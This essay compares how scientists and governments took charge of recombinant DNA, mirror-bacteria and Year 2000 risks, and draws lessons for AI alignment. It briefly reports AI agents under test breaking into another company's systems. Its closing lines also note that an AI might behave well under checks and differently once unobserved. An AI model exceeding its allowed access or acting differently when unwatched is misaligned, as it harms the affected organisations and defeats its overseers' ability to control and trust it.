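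Readers raised several objections in the comments on the first post in the series, also called *What just happened?*. One asked how things would have gone if nobody had tried to do alignment research at all, which Ngo doesn't settle. Another suggested that AI was simply much easier to make powerful than to align, and that any warning about its importance would inspire some people to race for it. If so, perhaps no available plan would have done much better. A third thought that many people would be glad Anthropic exists, because the company that would otherwise have taken its place might have cared less about safety. (Amodei co-founded Anthropic after leaving OpenAI.)

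Dai thinks the trouble started earlier. He says that for years MIRI itself planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team and possibly a single philosopher. Ngo answers that this plan at least failed gracefully, because its first step was theory. That seems fair, although MIRI deserves little credit for failing at that step.

Jan Kulveit, whose research group is in Prague, explains why restraint is rare. In early 2023 his group had ideas for making language models more capable, such as giving them somewhere to write down their thoughts. The group chose not to publish them and worked on theory instead. It got almost no credit, and for the next couple of years it struggled to raise money and keep staff. Donors can't easily reward restraint, because anyone can claim to have withheld a brilliant idea.

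If Ngo is partly right, an alignment researcher who misjudges the value of his work can bring the danger closer as well as waste his own career. The case for letting researchers follow their own judgement is then weaker for alignment than for asteroids, because improving a telescope doesn't bring an impact closer.

Current AI systems are better behaved than many people expected. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. *Have we already lost?* finds that improvised methods have achieved more than some expected. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough. A month later David Dalrymple, who directs a British government research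 programme, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

Both men changed their minds before July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The models' better behaviour doesn't refute Ngo, because learning from human feedback made them both easier to control and easier to sell.

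## How scientists take charge of a risk they are creating: recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria

Biologists have twice tried to control a danger from their own research before it had hurt anyone. In the 1970s they paused some experiments that joined genes from different organisms, and the main American funder had rules for the work less than three years after their first public letter. Since 2024 a second group, including people who once had a grant to build mirror bacteria, has been asking everyone not to build them. These biologists could delay the danger to some extent by stopping their own work, but the first alignment researchers couldn't have delayed advanced AI that way because other people were building it.

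### A telephone call and two letters

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at another laboratory, heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and called Berg to object. Berg asked other colleagues, found that he couldn't rule out the danger, and put off the experiment.

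The technique soon became much easier. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, scientists at two American academic laboratories worked out how to cut and join DNA from different species, making recombinant DNA, and put the result into a host cell. When one of them, Herbert Boyer, described the results at a conference in June 1973, people in the audience realised that many laboratories would soon be copying him. They voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, asking it to set up a committee to study the hazards. *Science* published the letter that September.

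The Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a second letter, which asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other was joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the U.S. government's funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting. Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who ran the other laboratory, both signed it, so the people asking for a pause were giving something up themselves. Nobody could enforce the pause, but scientists seem to have kept to it.

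### How Asilomar reached agreement

The NIH set up its committee that October, and the meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 people came, including a few journalists and lawyers (Michigan Public, 2025).

The historian Luis Campos told Ornes, in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, that Asilomar was "incredibly messy and human", though people often remember it as a model of calm responsibility. Nobel laureates argued on both sides. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now complained that his colleagues were putting off research because of "unknown and unquantifiable dangers". He later said he would rather eat bacteria carrying recombinant DNA than let a neighbour's dog lick him, according to Zadeh, in *The Doomsday Organism*.

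Campos says the scientists began to settle on guidelines only after the lawyers had brought up liability and laboratory leaks. The lawyers also warned that if the scientists weren't careful, people who knew and cared less about the field would step in. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist, also helped by suggesting that they work with bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The scientists could then stop arguing about whether the research was dangerous and match the precautions for each experiment to how dangerous it seemed.

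The NIH's June 1976 guidelines followed this approach. They sorted experiments by risk, required more secure laboratories and weaker bacteria for the riskier ones, and banned a few kinds. Scientists who ignored them could lose their grants.

All this went quickly partly because few laboratories could do the work at first, and their leaders mostly knew each other. The NIH funded so much American biomedical research that it could set binding conditions without waiting for Congress. Berg's standing also helped, since nobody could dismiss him as ignorant of the science. The pause was easy to accept because scientists gave up certain experiments for only a year or two and expected to resume most of them. Employees of AI developers have made collective appeals too, but a pause in AI development would have to hold between rival companies with private investors.

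### What the meeting left out

The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), observed that the meeting's organisers excluded possible abuses of the research and ethical questions such as human genetic engineering. The meeting focused "on the means, not the ends", that is, on whether the new tools were safe to handle. This was probably wise if the aim was to agree on something in four days, but no comparable meeting followed for the questions it left out.

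The most serious gap at Asilomar now looks like the omission of weapons. Soviet scientists attended while their government was starting a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. A treaty banning biological weapons came into force the following month, which may have made the subject seem closed. But the treaty had no inspectors, and a condition on American grants couldn't bind a Soviet weapons laboratory.

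The 1976 guidelines didn't bind companies that took no NIH money either. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first genetic engineering companies, that year. The public had no say in the research until some people insisted on one. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of local residents studied them. The panel let the work go ahead the next year with some extra precautions, which showed that people who weren't biologists could make a sensible decision about it.

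The organisers of the fiftieth-anniversary meeting, held at Asilomar in February 2025, tried to be more inclusive by inviting artists, students and people from civil society. A participant writing for ISAAA AfriCenter noted that Africa, absent in 1975, was represented this time. The wider guest list made agreement harder. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, published in the Los Angeles Review of Books, two participants explain that the organisers divided the event into five themes, and that there were too many interests for a single debate like the one in 1975. The 1975 meeting was fast partly because so many people and subjects were missing. Bossu (2025), in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*, complains that the 2025 meeting produced no joint statement.

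The feared harms from recombinant DNA never appeared, and the NIH began to relax its rules in 1978. Nobody had that evidence in 1975, so it doesn't show that Watson was right then. But Berg may have had mixed feelings about raising the alarm over his own work. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) begins with him reluctant to say whether he regretted it.

### What a mirror bacterium would be

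Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but one won't fit where the other does, just as a left hand doesn't fit a right glove. Chemists call such molecules chiral. Nearly all life uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA, and nobody knows why it uses these forms rather than their mirror images.

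A mirror bacterium would have every chiral molecule reversed. Its parts would still fit each other, so it ought to work normally, but they wouldn't fit our molecules. Our immune cells use chiral receptors to detect bacteria, so they might not detect this one.

Timothy Hand, an immunologist in Pittsburgh, wasn't worried when he first heard about mirror bacteria in 2024. He reasoned that the body can make antibodies against almost any shape, including a mirrored one. Then he considered that cells called macrophages must first detect the invader and take hold of it, and that they do both with chiral proteins, which may not work on mirrored molecules. If these steps fail, the body may never produce useful amounts of antibodies.

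Food would be scarcer for a mirror bacterium, since it couldn't digest most of what other bacteria eat. But some nutrients have no handedness, including glycerol, which is found in people, animals and plants. Sebastian Oehm, a synthetic biologist who worked on the 2024 technical report, told Zadeh that the bacterium would grow slowly but still multiply, because so little would kill it. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it. In Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025), the chemist and Nobel laureate Jack Szostak says he is completely sure they couldn't. Most antibiotics have a handedness too, and the first computer simulations suggest that few would work against it.

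A mirror bacterium could kill someone without being poisonous. John Glass, who leads synthetic biology at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California, compares it to the mucus that suffocates people with cystic fibrosis by taking up space in their lungs.

Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet. By most estimates, it will become possible in ten to thirty years. James Smith, who works on the problem full time, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people estimate it would cost $500 million to $1 billion.

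### The people who planned to build one

The first warning came in 1992, when a team made the first mirror-image protein. Chemists at Purdue University pointed out in *Science* that a mirror organism would be immune to attack by normal life, and advised anyone planning to make one to consider this first. Hardly anybody thought about the danger for the next quarter of a century. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, told Ornes that it seemed almost purely theoretical, because a whole microbe was so far beyond a single protein. That was a fair reason not to act in 1992, but nobody was responsible for revisiting the warning as the chemistry improved.

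In February 2019 about thirty synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the U.S. National Science Foundation to fund, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool", says Glass, who was there. He adds that nobody in the room was an immunologist or an expert on infectious disease. Chemists didn't know how close biologists were to building cells from scratch, and biologists didn't know how large a mirror molecule chemists could make. That year the foundation gave about $4 million to a team that planned to "design, construct and safely deploy" mirror cells. (Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* gives the sum as $3 million.) Public funders in China and Europe supported similar work.

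The person who took the danger seriously, Kevin Esvelt of MIT, came from outside this group. He had developed a way to spread a genetic change through a whole wild species and had then urged people to be very careful with it. Open Philanthropy, a foundation which also funded much of the early work on AI alignment, had been compiling files on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and someone on its staff suggested looking at mirror life. It began funding Esvelt in 2019. The more he read about mirror organisms, the more worried he became. In February 2022 he described his concerns to Relman at a restaurant near Washington, hoping to hear that he had missed something.

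Relman hadn't spotted a mistake in the argument, so he went home and asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists to look for one. None of them could reassure him, and each found something in the argument that was new to them. He and Szostak then brought together a larger group, which by late 2023 was treating the danger as a hypothesis to disprove.

One of the people they asked was Kate Adamala, a biochemist at the University of Minnesota who had shared the 2019 grant. She had wanted to build a mirror cell because anyone who could do that would understand what life needs. She told Zadeh that her change of mind was "very gradual", and she told Ornes she was embarrassed that she hadn't been the first to raise the risks. Glass took longer to persuade than one might expect of someone who works with dangerous bacteria. When Relman and a biologist from Open Philanthropy visited him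 in early 2024, he thought at first that the danger couldn't be real, then began to feel ill as he realised that twenty years of his own work might be helping to bring it about.

Pollack and Esvelt both noticed a danger that the people doing the work had missed. Each knew enough biology to follow the experiment, but neither was intent on doing it himself. Funding also mattered. Science funders normally look for promising research, and in this case several were paying for the dangerous project. Open Philanthropy was unusual in paying someone to look for what might go wrong.

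Zadeh links the foundation's interest to longtermism, the view that the welfare of people far in the future matters a great deal, which makes preventing even an unlikely extinction seem urgent. That may explain why the foundation paid for the research, but not why people like Hand and Glass, who didn't start from that view, came to agree. But scientists who weren't convinced by the argument would presumably not have joined the authors, so the group's unanimity isn't much evidence in itself.

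### Going public

On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including 16 members of national academies and two Nobel laureates, published their warning in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. They argued that nobody should create mirror organisms unless strong evidence emerged that these would not be extremely dangerous. According to AAI (2025), an association of immunologists, they asked funders to commit to not supporting such research and scientists to pause it.

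Publishing a way to end much of life on Earth could help someone do it. The group explained its decision in a passage that a reader copied into the forum discussion of the *Technical report on mirror bacteria*, saying that well-meaning scientists would probably end up creating mirror bacteria in the ordinary course of research if nobody raised serious concerns. The group had also roughly followed the advice that Bostrom and his colleagues give to anyone tempted to act alone. Esvelt had shared his reasons with Relman almost three years before publication, and the group had since asked many people to find mistakes and briefed the White House and other parts of the U.S. government.

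The same people then helped to found the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that Smith leads, to study the danger and organise discussion. Its donors include Open Philanthropy and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) lists meetings or talks at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the U.S. National Academies. Some participants in the 2025 Asilomar meeting signed an appeal not to create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it wouldn't pose severe risks. By April, 96 experts from more than twenty countries had endorsed the appeal. It doesn't contradict Bossu's complaint, since the meeting as a whole issued nothing.

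Several American funders, including the Sloan Foundation, have said they won't pay for research aimed at creating mirror organisms. Britain's main public funder has not gone as far, but has added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. In March 2026 a brief on *Mirror Life* from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for international safeguards well before anyone can create mirror life. The most recent large meeting took place in Singapore on 28 and 29 September.

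The public has paid little attention to mirror life. Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist at the University of Chicago, had expected an outcry and was shocked when none came. Even at a huge synthetic biology fair in Paris in October 2025, most of the audience at the only talk on the subject had heard little or nothing about it.

### Scientists who think the danger overstated

Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist in Texas, puts mirror organisms at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. He argues that a mirror bacterium would be short of food and face fierce competition from organisms adapted to its surroundings. This is a good objection to the idea that mirror bacteria would take over the oceans. It works less well for infections, because healthy blood contains very few other bacteria to compete with and, as Smith says, a mirror bacterium only has to grow to do harm.

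Others point to glycans, sugar chains that already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, even on some microbes that cause disease. The immune system can recognise both forms, so it may be better able to detect a mirror bacterium than the warning suggests.

Scientists should be able to test, without making mirror bacteria, whether immune defences would detect them. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, says this shouldn't be hard for someone with a laboratory and some money. His organisation has listed experiments that wouldn't bring anyone closer to building mirror bacteria. If such tests showed a strong immune response, the case for alarm would be much weaker, though nobody can safely test the claims about oceans and forests.

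Alexander Titus, a member of a U.S. commission on biotechnology, worries that a remote "doomsday scenario" takes attention from existing threats, and that biologists will seem to be raising false alarms. Ellington also asks what else we might prevent by acting 25 years early. These are objections to spending a lot on the problem rather than to the warning itself, and so far people have spent very little on it. Forbidding a project that few if any scientists still want to pursue would sacrifice little.

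The more serious disagreement is over how early to stop. Adamala and others would stop at the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that builds proteins, and she thinks anyone who had a mirrored one would find the rest of the path to a mirror cell fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, of Westlake University in China, has spent about ten years trying to make one. He says it could more efficiently produce drugs made of mirror molecules, which are useful because the body's enzymes can't easily break them down. He also says there is still an enormous gap between a ribosome and a living cell. Fady would prefer that no one made mirror ribosomes, but could accept them if nobody ever put one into a cell.

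Zhu has an interest in his own project, but Adamala also had an interest in hers and gave it up, so it seems better to judge both by their arguments. On this point they mainly disagree about how hard the later steps are, and neither can know until somebody goes further.

### Whether any government has a duty to prevent it

Since July 2026, the United States has partly restricted the creation of mirror organisms. A government policy dated 20 July forbids federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, roughly work that could make a biological agent more harmful. A footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms, which Wain-Hobson welcomes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*.

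The policy puts duties on federal agencies, research institutions and individual scientists. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that institutions with federal money for life-science research must check all such work, proposed or under way, and name a responsible official. Those who break the rules can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. If a condition on grants counts as a duty for recombinant DNA, it should count here too. In that case, the wait for a duty ended about 19 months after the *Science* article, or 34 years after the Purdue chemists' warning.

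The policy still falls far short of putting someone in charge of the risk. It isn't a statute, so a later administration could withdraw it fairly easily. Its requirements come with federal funding, and although institutions must also monitor some of their other research, a company with only private investors could build a mirror bacterium without breaking it. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the policy is too vague to show what the government will fund. There is less oversight abroad, and The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, by co-hosts of the Singapore meeting, notes that no binding worldwide ban exists.

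### The two cases step by step

| Step | Recombinant DNA | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the danger | Pollack in 1971, a conference audience in 1973 | Purdue chemists in 1992, Esvelt after 2019 |
| Recruit credible people | Berg and ten colleagues, 1974 | Relman and Szostak, then 38 authors, 2022–2024 |
| Pause | Two kinds of experiment, from July 1974 | The aim of building one, with no end date |
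| Write rules | Asilomar in 1975, NIH guidelines in 1976 | Appeals and recommendations, but no agreed stopping point |
| Find an enforcer | The NIH, through its grants | U.S. agencies, through their grants, since July 2026 |

Scientists took much longer to notice the risk from mirror bacteria, but events since then have followed a similar sequence. In both cases the enforcer was a government that paid for the research. The pause is harder to check this time. Writers for Think Global Health say that, to their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which summarises a report by the research organisation RAND, says that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell, but it doesn't say whether any of them still have that goal.

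Rules against mirror bacteria also have to achieve more than the 1976 guidelines, which set out how scientists could do risky work safely. Those guidelines could tolerate an occasional breach, because a weakened bacterium that escaped would probably die. RAND's researchers argue that the first successful mirror organism might already be impossible to contain. The rules therefore have to stop everyone, including companies, secret laboratories and governments that want a weapon, which are roughly the groups that Asilomar left out. Few people have half a billion dollars to spend on making mirror bacteria, but the cost will fall as the techniques improve. Early in 2026 researchers at Adamala's own university reported an artificial cell, made from non-living chemicals, that could grow and divide for a few generations. The cell isn't mirrored, but somebody could learn from it how to start up a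 mirror cell.

### Firefighter and arsonist

Some people find it odd that scientists who create a danger should also decide how large it is and what to do about it. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar's legacy lies more in the approach to scientific self-regulation it established than in its rules. The lawyers' warning in 1975 shows what the scientists had to gain. By acting first, they kept the decision away from people who might have been stricter, and they defined the danger as a laboratory safety problem, which they were well placed to fix.

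Some critics quoted by GMWatch make a sharper version of this charge. They call the mirror-life warning virtue signalling, and say that warning about something decades away lets scientists avoid an argument about gain-of-function research, which is happening now. Whatever the scientists' motives, gain-of-function research has not escaped attention, since the American policy of 2026 restricts it along with mirror-life research.

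The usual reply is that nobody else could have raised the alarm. A legislator wouldn't have known in 1973 what Boyer's results made possible, or in 2022 which immune receptors are chiral. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, called the 2024 warning "a role model of responsible science" in a ZME Science article. Adamala and others also argued against their own project, which people protecting their interests would be unlikely to do.

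This is a good defence of scientists who give warnings, but a weaker defence of letting them decide the rules. *Risks of mirror bacteria*, from the J. Craig Venter Institute, where some of the authors work, recommends continuing research on mirror molecules because it doesn't directly enable anyone to create the bacteria. That is probably right about most of these molecules. But people who work in the field have reason to want little of it forbidden, and the Cambridge panel is some evidence that others can judge such questions once experts have explained them.

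Lentzos thinks a halt needs "something with teeth". She would look to funders and journals, because a scientist can't have much of a career without them. They could stop most open research, but they rely heavily on advice from scientists in the same field, and a secret programme needs neither funders nor journals. People keep telling Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe that it is too early for rules, so she wants them to agree on which signs would show that it no longer is, and on who should watch for them. A working mirror ribosome would be an obvious sign, and for now the scientist who made it would probably be the first to know.

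## How a government appoints an owner: the Year 2000 computer problem

The faulty programs behind the Year 2000 problem were already running in banks, power companies and government departments, and many would fail on a known date unless somebody repaired them. People couldn't hold back the danger by postponing their own work, as biologists could with recombinant DNA. In February 1998, less than two years before the deadline, President Clinton put one man in charge of the American response. January 2000 passed with few serious failures, and people still argue about how much credit he and the others who worked on the problem deserve.

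### Two missing digits

Programmers stored years as two digits, such as 68 for 1968, and had the computer supply the 19. This worked until a program had to handle a date after 1999 and read 00 as 1900. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a February 1999 report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives the example of a program that calculates the time from July 1998 to July 2005. The answer is seven years, but a faulty program might calculate 93. It might then crash, which is easy to notice, or keep producing wrong figures for months.

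Storing years as two digits made sense at first. Invention & Technology's *Why You Need To Understand Y2k* (1999) reports that leasing a megabyte of disk storage cost about $175 a month in 1963, or around $900 in 1999 money. Dates may have taken up 3% of all data, so dropping the century saved about 1% of storage. By 1999 a megabyte cost less than ten cents a month, but programmers were still writing two-digit years. The Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem* attributes this to habit and to the need for new systems to work with old ones.

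Programmers had been able to use four-digit years for about four decades. Bob Bemer, who helped create the business programming language COBOL, had given it a feature that let programmers choose the length of a date. According to Time's *The History And The Hype* (1999), he did this for a group of Mormons whose family records went back several centuries. Bemer later wrote that there would have been nothing to worry about if programmers had typed "PIC 9999" for the year instead of "PIC 99".

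Competition helped keep two-digit years in use. IBM's System/360, released in 1964, had room for four-digit years. But Honeywell was about to sell a cheap machine that could run programs written for an older IBM computer, and IBM was afraid of losing customers. So IBM hurried to make the System/360 run the old programs too, with their two-digit years. This secured IBM's hold on the market and preserved the fault for another generation.

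Everyone involved could leave the repair to a successor. A programmer in 1970 expected somebody to replace the program long before 2000. A manager who paid for the repair in 1980 would have seen no benefit for twenty years, and by then someone else would have his job. The Senate committee adds that few people wanted to be associated with a repair that might fail. In Gihyo's *Pacific Connection* column in 1997, the consultant James A. Jones complains that the work has an immovable deadline, no place in the budget and "no sponsor". This was a case of the problem of many hands, and Bemer told Time that it was "the fault of everybody, just everybody".

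Some of this waiting was sensible, because many programs from 1970 went out of use and repairing them would have been a waste. But programmers also reused old code because they knew it worked, and repeatedly altered it, so by 1999 some organisations no longer knew where the dates were in their programs. By then there were about 1.2 trillion lines of code to check.

### Bemer and de Jager

Bemer tried to get the U.S. government to declare 1970 "the year of the computer" to draw attention to the problem, and his obituary in The Independent says he "somewhat overreached himself". The Online Archive of California's *Guide to the Robert (Bob) Bemer papers* lists the two warnings he then published, one in Honeywell's own computer journal in 1971 and one in a more widely read magazine in 1979. Time says people responded with derision. Bemer retired in 1982.

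Peter de Jager noticed the problem in 1977, in his first job, as a computer operator at IBM in Canada. He typed 77 when entering the date in a banking system, and wondered whether the machine had any record of the century. Time reports that when he told his manager, the manager laughed and said it wouldn't be a problem until de Jager was 45. For about 13 years, de Jager joked about it at conferences like everyone else. He had seen the danger and left it to other people, much as Wei Dai did with AI.

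By 1991 he had changed his mind. In September 1993 he published an article called "Doomsday 2000", which opens by comparing the wait for 2000 to the slow moment before a car crash. Two years later he was giving more than 85 lectures a year.

Time suggests that people listened to de Jager rather than Bemer because the date was closer and de Jager was more frightening. Bemer had written drily that programs might "fail from ambiguity", while de Jager said people would have no water or power. The date probably mattered more, because managers in 1995, unlike those in 1979, couldn't safely assume that they would have left their jobs by 2000. The frightening tone also had a drawback, because it led people to compare January 2000 with a very severe disaster.

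Both men eventually had a financial interest in the problem, de Jager through his lectures and Bemer through a company that offered repairs. That is a weak reason to distrust Bemer, who had been giving the same warning for more than twenty years before there was any money in it.

### Grading the agencies

A House subcommittee under Stephen Horn, a California Republican, held the first congressional hearing on the subject in April 1996. That July it began grading federal agencies, and most did badly. Horn told the House in September 1997 that the Social Security Administration had the highest grade, an A-minus, and that some agencies were doing worse than the year before (Congressional Record (1997)).

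Members of Congress also kept asking the President to put somebody in charge. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan did so in 1996. Four House members from both parties asked for an executive order in July 1997, according to Route Fifty's *Hill calls for 2000 czar* (1997), and Senator Robert Bennett suggested a "czar" that November. Clinton signed an order on 4 February 1998. The order came 27 years after Bemer's first article, about as long as the asteroid mandate took, but less than two years after the first hearing.

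### What Koskinen could and couldn't do

The new man was John Koskinen. He had been deputy director for management at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending, until July 1997. He was on holiday in Morocco with his wife when he got the call from Washington, according to Nextgov's *Koskinen vs. Y2K* (1998).

The order, which the White House's *Year 2000 Conversion* (1998) prints in full, made him chair of a new council and set out how he would work:

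- He had the rank of Assistant to the President, and he and the director of OMB had to report to the President at least every three months.
- Every agency head had to give the problem the highest priority and lend him staff and information when he asked.
- Each department had to send the council an official senior enough to commit its money and people.
- He could draw on agencies for whatever else he needed, within the law.

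This arrangement nearly meets the four-part test for owning a risk, at least for the government's own computers. Koskinen had a duty assigned to him by name. He had hardly any means of his own, but he could borrow them. The order gave him oversight of the agencies but no power to dismiss anyone or switch off a computer, so his influence depended on agency heads believing that the President would back him. He answered to the President, and in practice to Congress and the press, but the order barred anyone from going to court to enforce it.

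OMB, which set the deadlines, moved them up around the time Koskinen was appointed. Agencies now had to finish repairing their critical systems by September 1998 and have them in use by March 1999, eight months earlier than planned. That left time to find out which repairs hadn't worked. Agencies had been reporting every quarter since May 1997, and from mid-1998 the slower ones had to report every month. Vice President Gore and Koskinen met the heads of the agencies furthest behind. To find enough programmers, the government let agencies rehire retired staff on full pay without cutting their pensions. Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency money.

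In June 1998, four months after the order, Horn lowered the government's grade from a D-minus to an F because the work had slowed down (Government Executive (1998)). Only 13 of the 24 main departments and agencies met the March 1999 deadline. By November the grade had risen to a B-plus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Ready for Y2K, Lawmaker Says*. The share of critical systems that were ready rose from 21% in May 1997 to 99.9% by December 1999.

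Those percentages come from *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO thinks central leadership was pivotal. It may well be right, but it relied heavily on agencies' own accounts and on a meeting of people who had run the effort, including the executive director of Koskinen's council. Agencies would also have sped up somewhat under any arrangement as the deadline approached. The evidence that the grades helped is more specific, because the Department of Energy said they got the attention of its senior managers.

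### Getting companies to talk

Most of the computers people worried about belonged to companies, and Koskinen couldn't give companies orders. His council set up more than 25 working groups for different industries, which dealt with over 250 organisations. But companies had good reasons to keep quiet about how prepared they were.

Congress first tried to make companies disclose their Year 2000 problems. In November 1997 Bennett introduced a bill to force the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, to demand more information from listed companies. The bill put pressure on the SEC, which reminded companies that disclosure law already covered the problem. The disclosures in March 1998 were poor. The Senate Special Committee found that some companies left the subject out on the grounds that it didn't matter to their business, and that many said privately they would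 rather pay a fine than see their share price fall. The SEC issued fuller guidance after a hearing that June.

Fining companies for staying silent worked badly when telling the truth could cost them more than the fine, so Congress also tried to make it safer to share information. Companies worried that sharing it with competitors might break antitrust law, and that customers could sue over anything they said about a product. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998 gave them limited protection against both risks. Afterwards, several large telephone companies offered to share what they knew with smaller ones, and electricity companies held regional meetings on faulty chips and how to test for them.

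A further law in July 1999 restricted lawsuits over the failures themselves. Its supporters wanted companies to spend their time on repairs rather than in court. But a supplier that had made no repairs now had somewhat less to fear, so the law slightly weakened the fourth part of ownership, answering for failure. Limiting liability seems worthwhile when it gets companies to share information, since a company that hides a fault helps nobody. The case for protecting companies from suits over actual damage is weaker.

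### What it cost

In its final report, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) collects these estimates:

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OMB | U.S. federal government | $8.34 billion |
| Commerce Department | U.S. government and businesses | About $100 billion |
| International Data Corporation | United States | $134 billion |
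| Gartner Group | United States | $150–225 billion |
| International Data Corporation | World | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |

The federal figure is the firmest. It is more than three times the government's first estimate of $2.3 billion, which appears in GAO testimony also titled *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*. The other figures depend on what one counts. Many organisations took the chance to replace old equipment that they would soon have had to replace anyway. The Commerce Department pointed out that some of the spending brought such purchases forward, in which case the true cost was lower than the table suggests.

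### Whether the work was needed

Hundreds of things went wrong in January 2000, but none caused serious disruption. The Defense Department at first couldn't process information from one of its intelligence satellite systems, which it didn't fully restore until 3 January. A system that warns pilots of dangerous winds failed at eight sites for about two hours, which could have mattered in bad weather. Koskinen said that month that the quiet showed the repairs had worked, not that the problem had been minor (USINFO's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000)). The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body created under the United Nations, also claimed that the work had averted a crisis, though both it and Koskinen were judging their own efforts.

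You would expect a quiet January in a country that had made the repairs, whether or not the danger was real. Suppose you had thought there was a 50% chance of serious disruption if nobody did anything, and that repairs would prevent it 95% of the time. After a quiet January in that country, you should still put the chance that the danger was real at about 49%, barely lower than before. If a country had repaired nothing, and a real danger would have had only a 10% chance of passing it by, a quiet January there should cut your estimate from 50% to about 9%.

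So the best evidence comes from places that did little. Most analysts agree that Italy, Spain and Russia spent less per head than the United States, yet those countries also had few computer problems in January 2000. The Senate committee, which had expected more trouble abroad, offered several explanations. These countries depended less on computers, multinational companies had repaired their systems there, and late starters could copy American tools and do much of the work in the last two months of 1999. Many had also put extra staff on duty, gone back to working by hand, or set their computers' clocks back.

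These explanations are all plausible, although a committee that has made a wrong prediction has an obvious motive to find reasons for the error. Even if they are all correct, they suggest that some countries got through with much cheaper measures, so the United States could have spent less. They don't show that it could have spent nothing, because somebody had to write the tools that the late starters copied.

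Bennett's other explanation was that people abroad had been too embarrassed to report their failures (Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*). Some evidence supports this. The committee found that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported incidents there. But a power cut is much harder to hide than a company's billing error, so the unreported failures were probably small.

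One of the main fears, that chips built into machinery would fail, was greatly exaggerated. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of these chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested a failure rate of 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower.

Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, sent back claims from some of those who hadn't made the repairs. By mid-February its contractors had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, from 872 senders. Most came from doctors and other providers that hadn't upgraded their systems. So the fault was real, but having a few claims sent back was only a nuisance. If Medicare's own computers had been at fault, far more providers would have gone unpaid at the same time.

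The committee concluded that the effort was justified given what people knew in 1998 and early 1999. That seems right for the repairs to critical systems. But nobody can tell from what happened in January 2000 whether it was worth spending $100 billion, rather than perhaps half that and fixing the rest as it broke. The tests programmers ran beforehand, setting a computer's clock forward to 2000 to see what broke, would be better evidence. A record of how the system failed before the repair would help anyone who wants credit for preventing a problem.

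This kind of success brings officials little reward. When the power stayed on, many people decided that Koskinen had wasted their money, though they would have blamed him if it had failed.

### What AI alignment lacks

The Year 2000 problem had a fixed date, so OMB could count back from it to set deadlines, and Horn could tell who was late. The coordinator the U.S. government named for AI in October 2026 has no date to work towards, because nobody knows when AI systems will become too capable for people to supervise.

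Programmers also knew what the fault was, although finding every two-digit year was tedious. AI developers, by contrast, may not be able to tell whether a model has the aims they intended. Programmers could test a repair by moving the clock forward, but AI developers have no equivalent test for a system that might behave well while people can check its work and differently once they can't.

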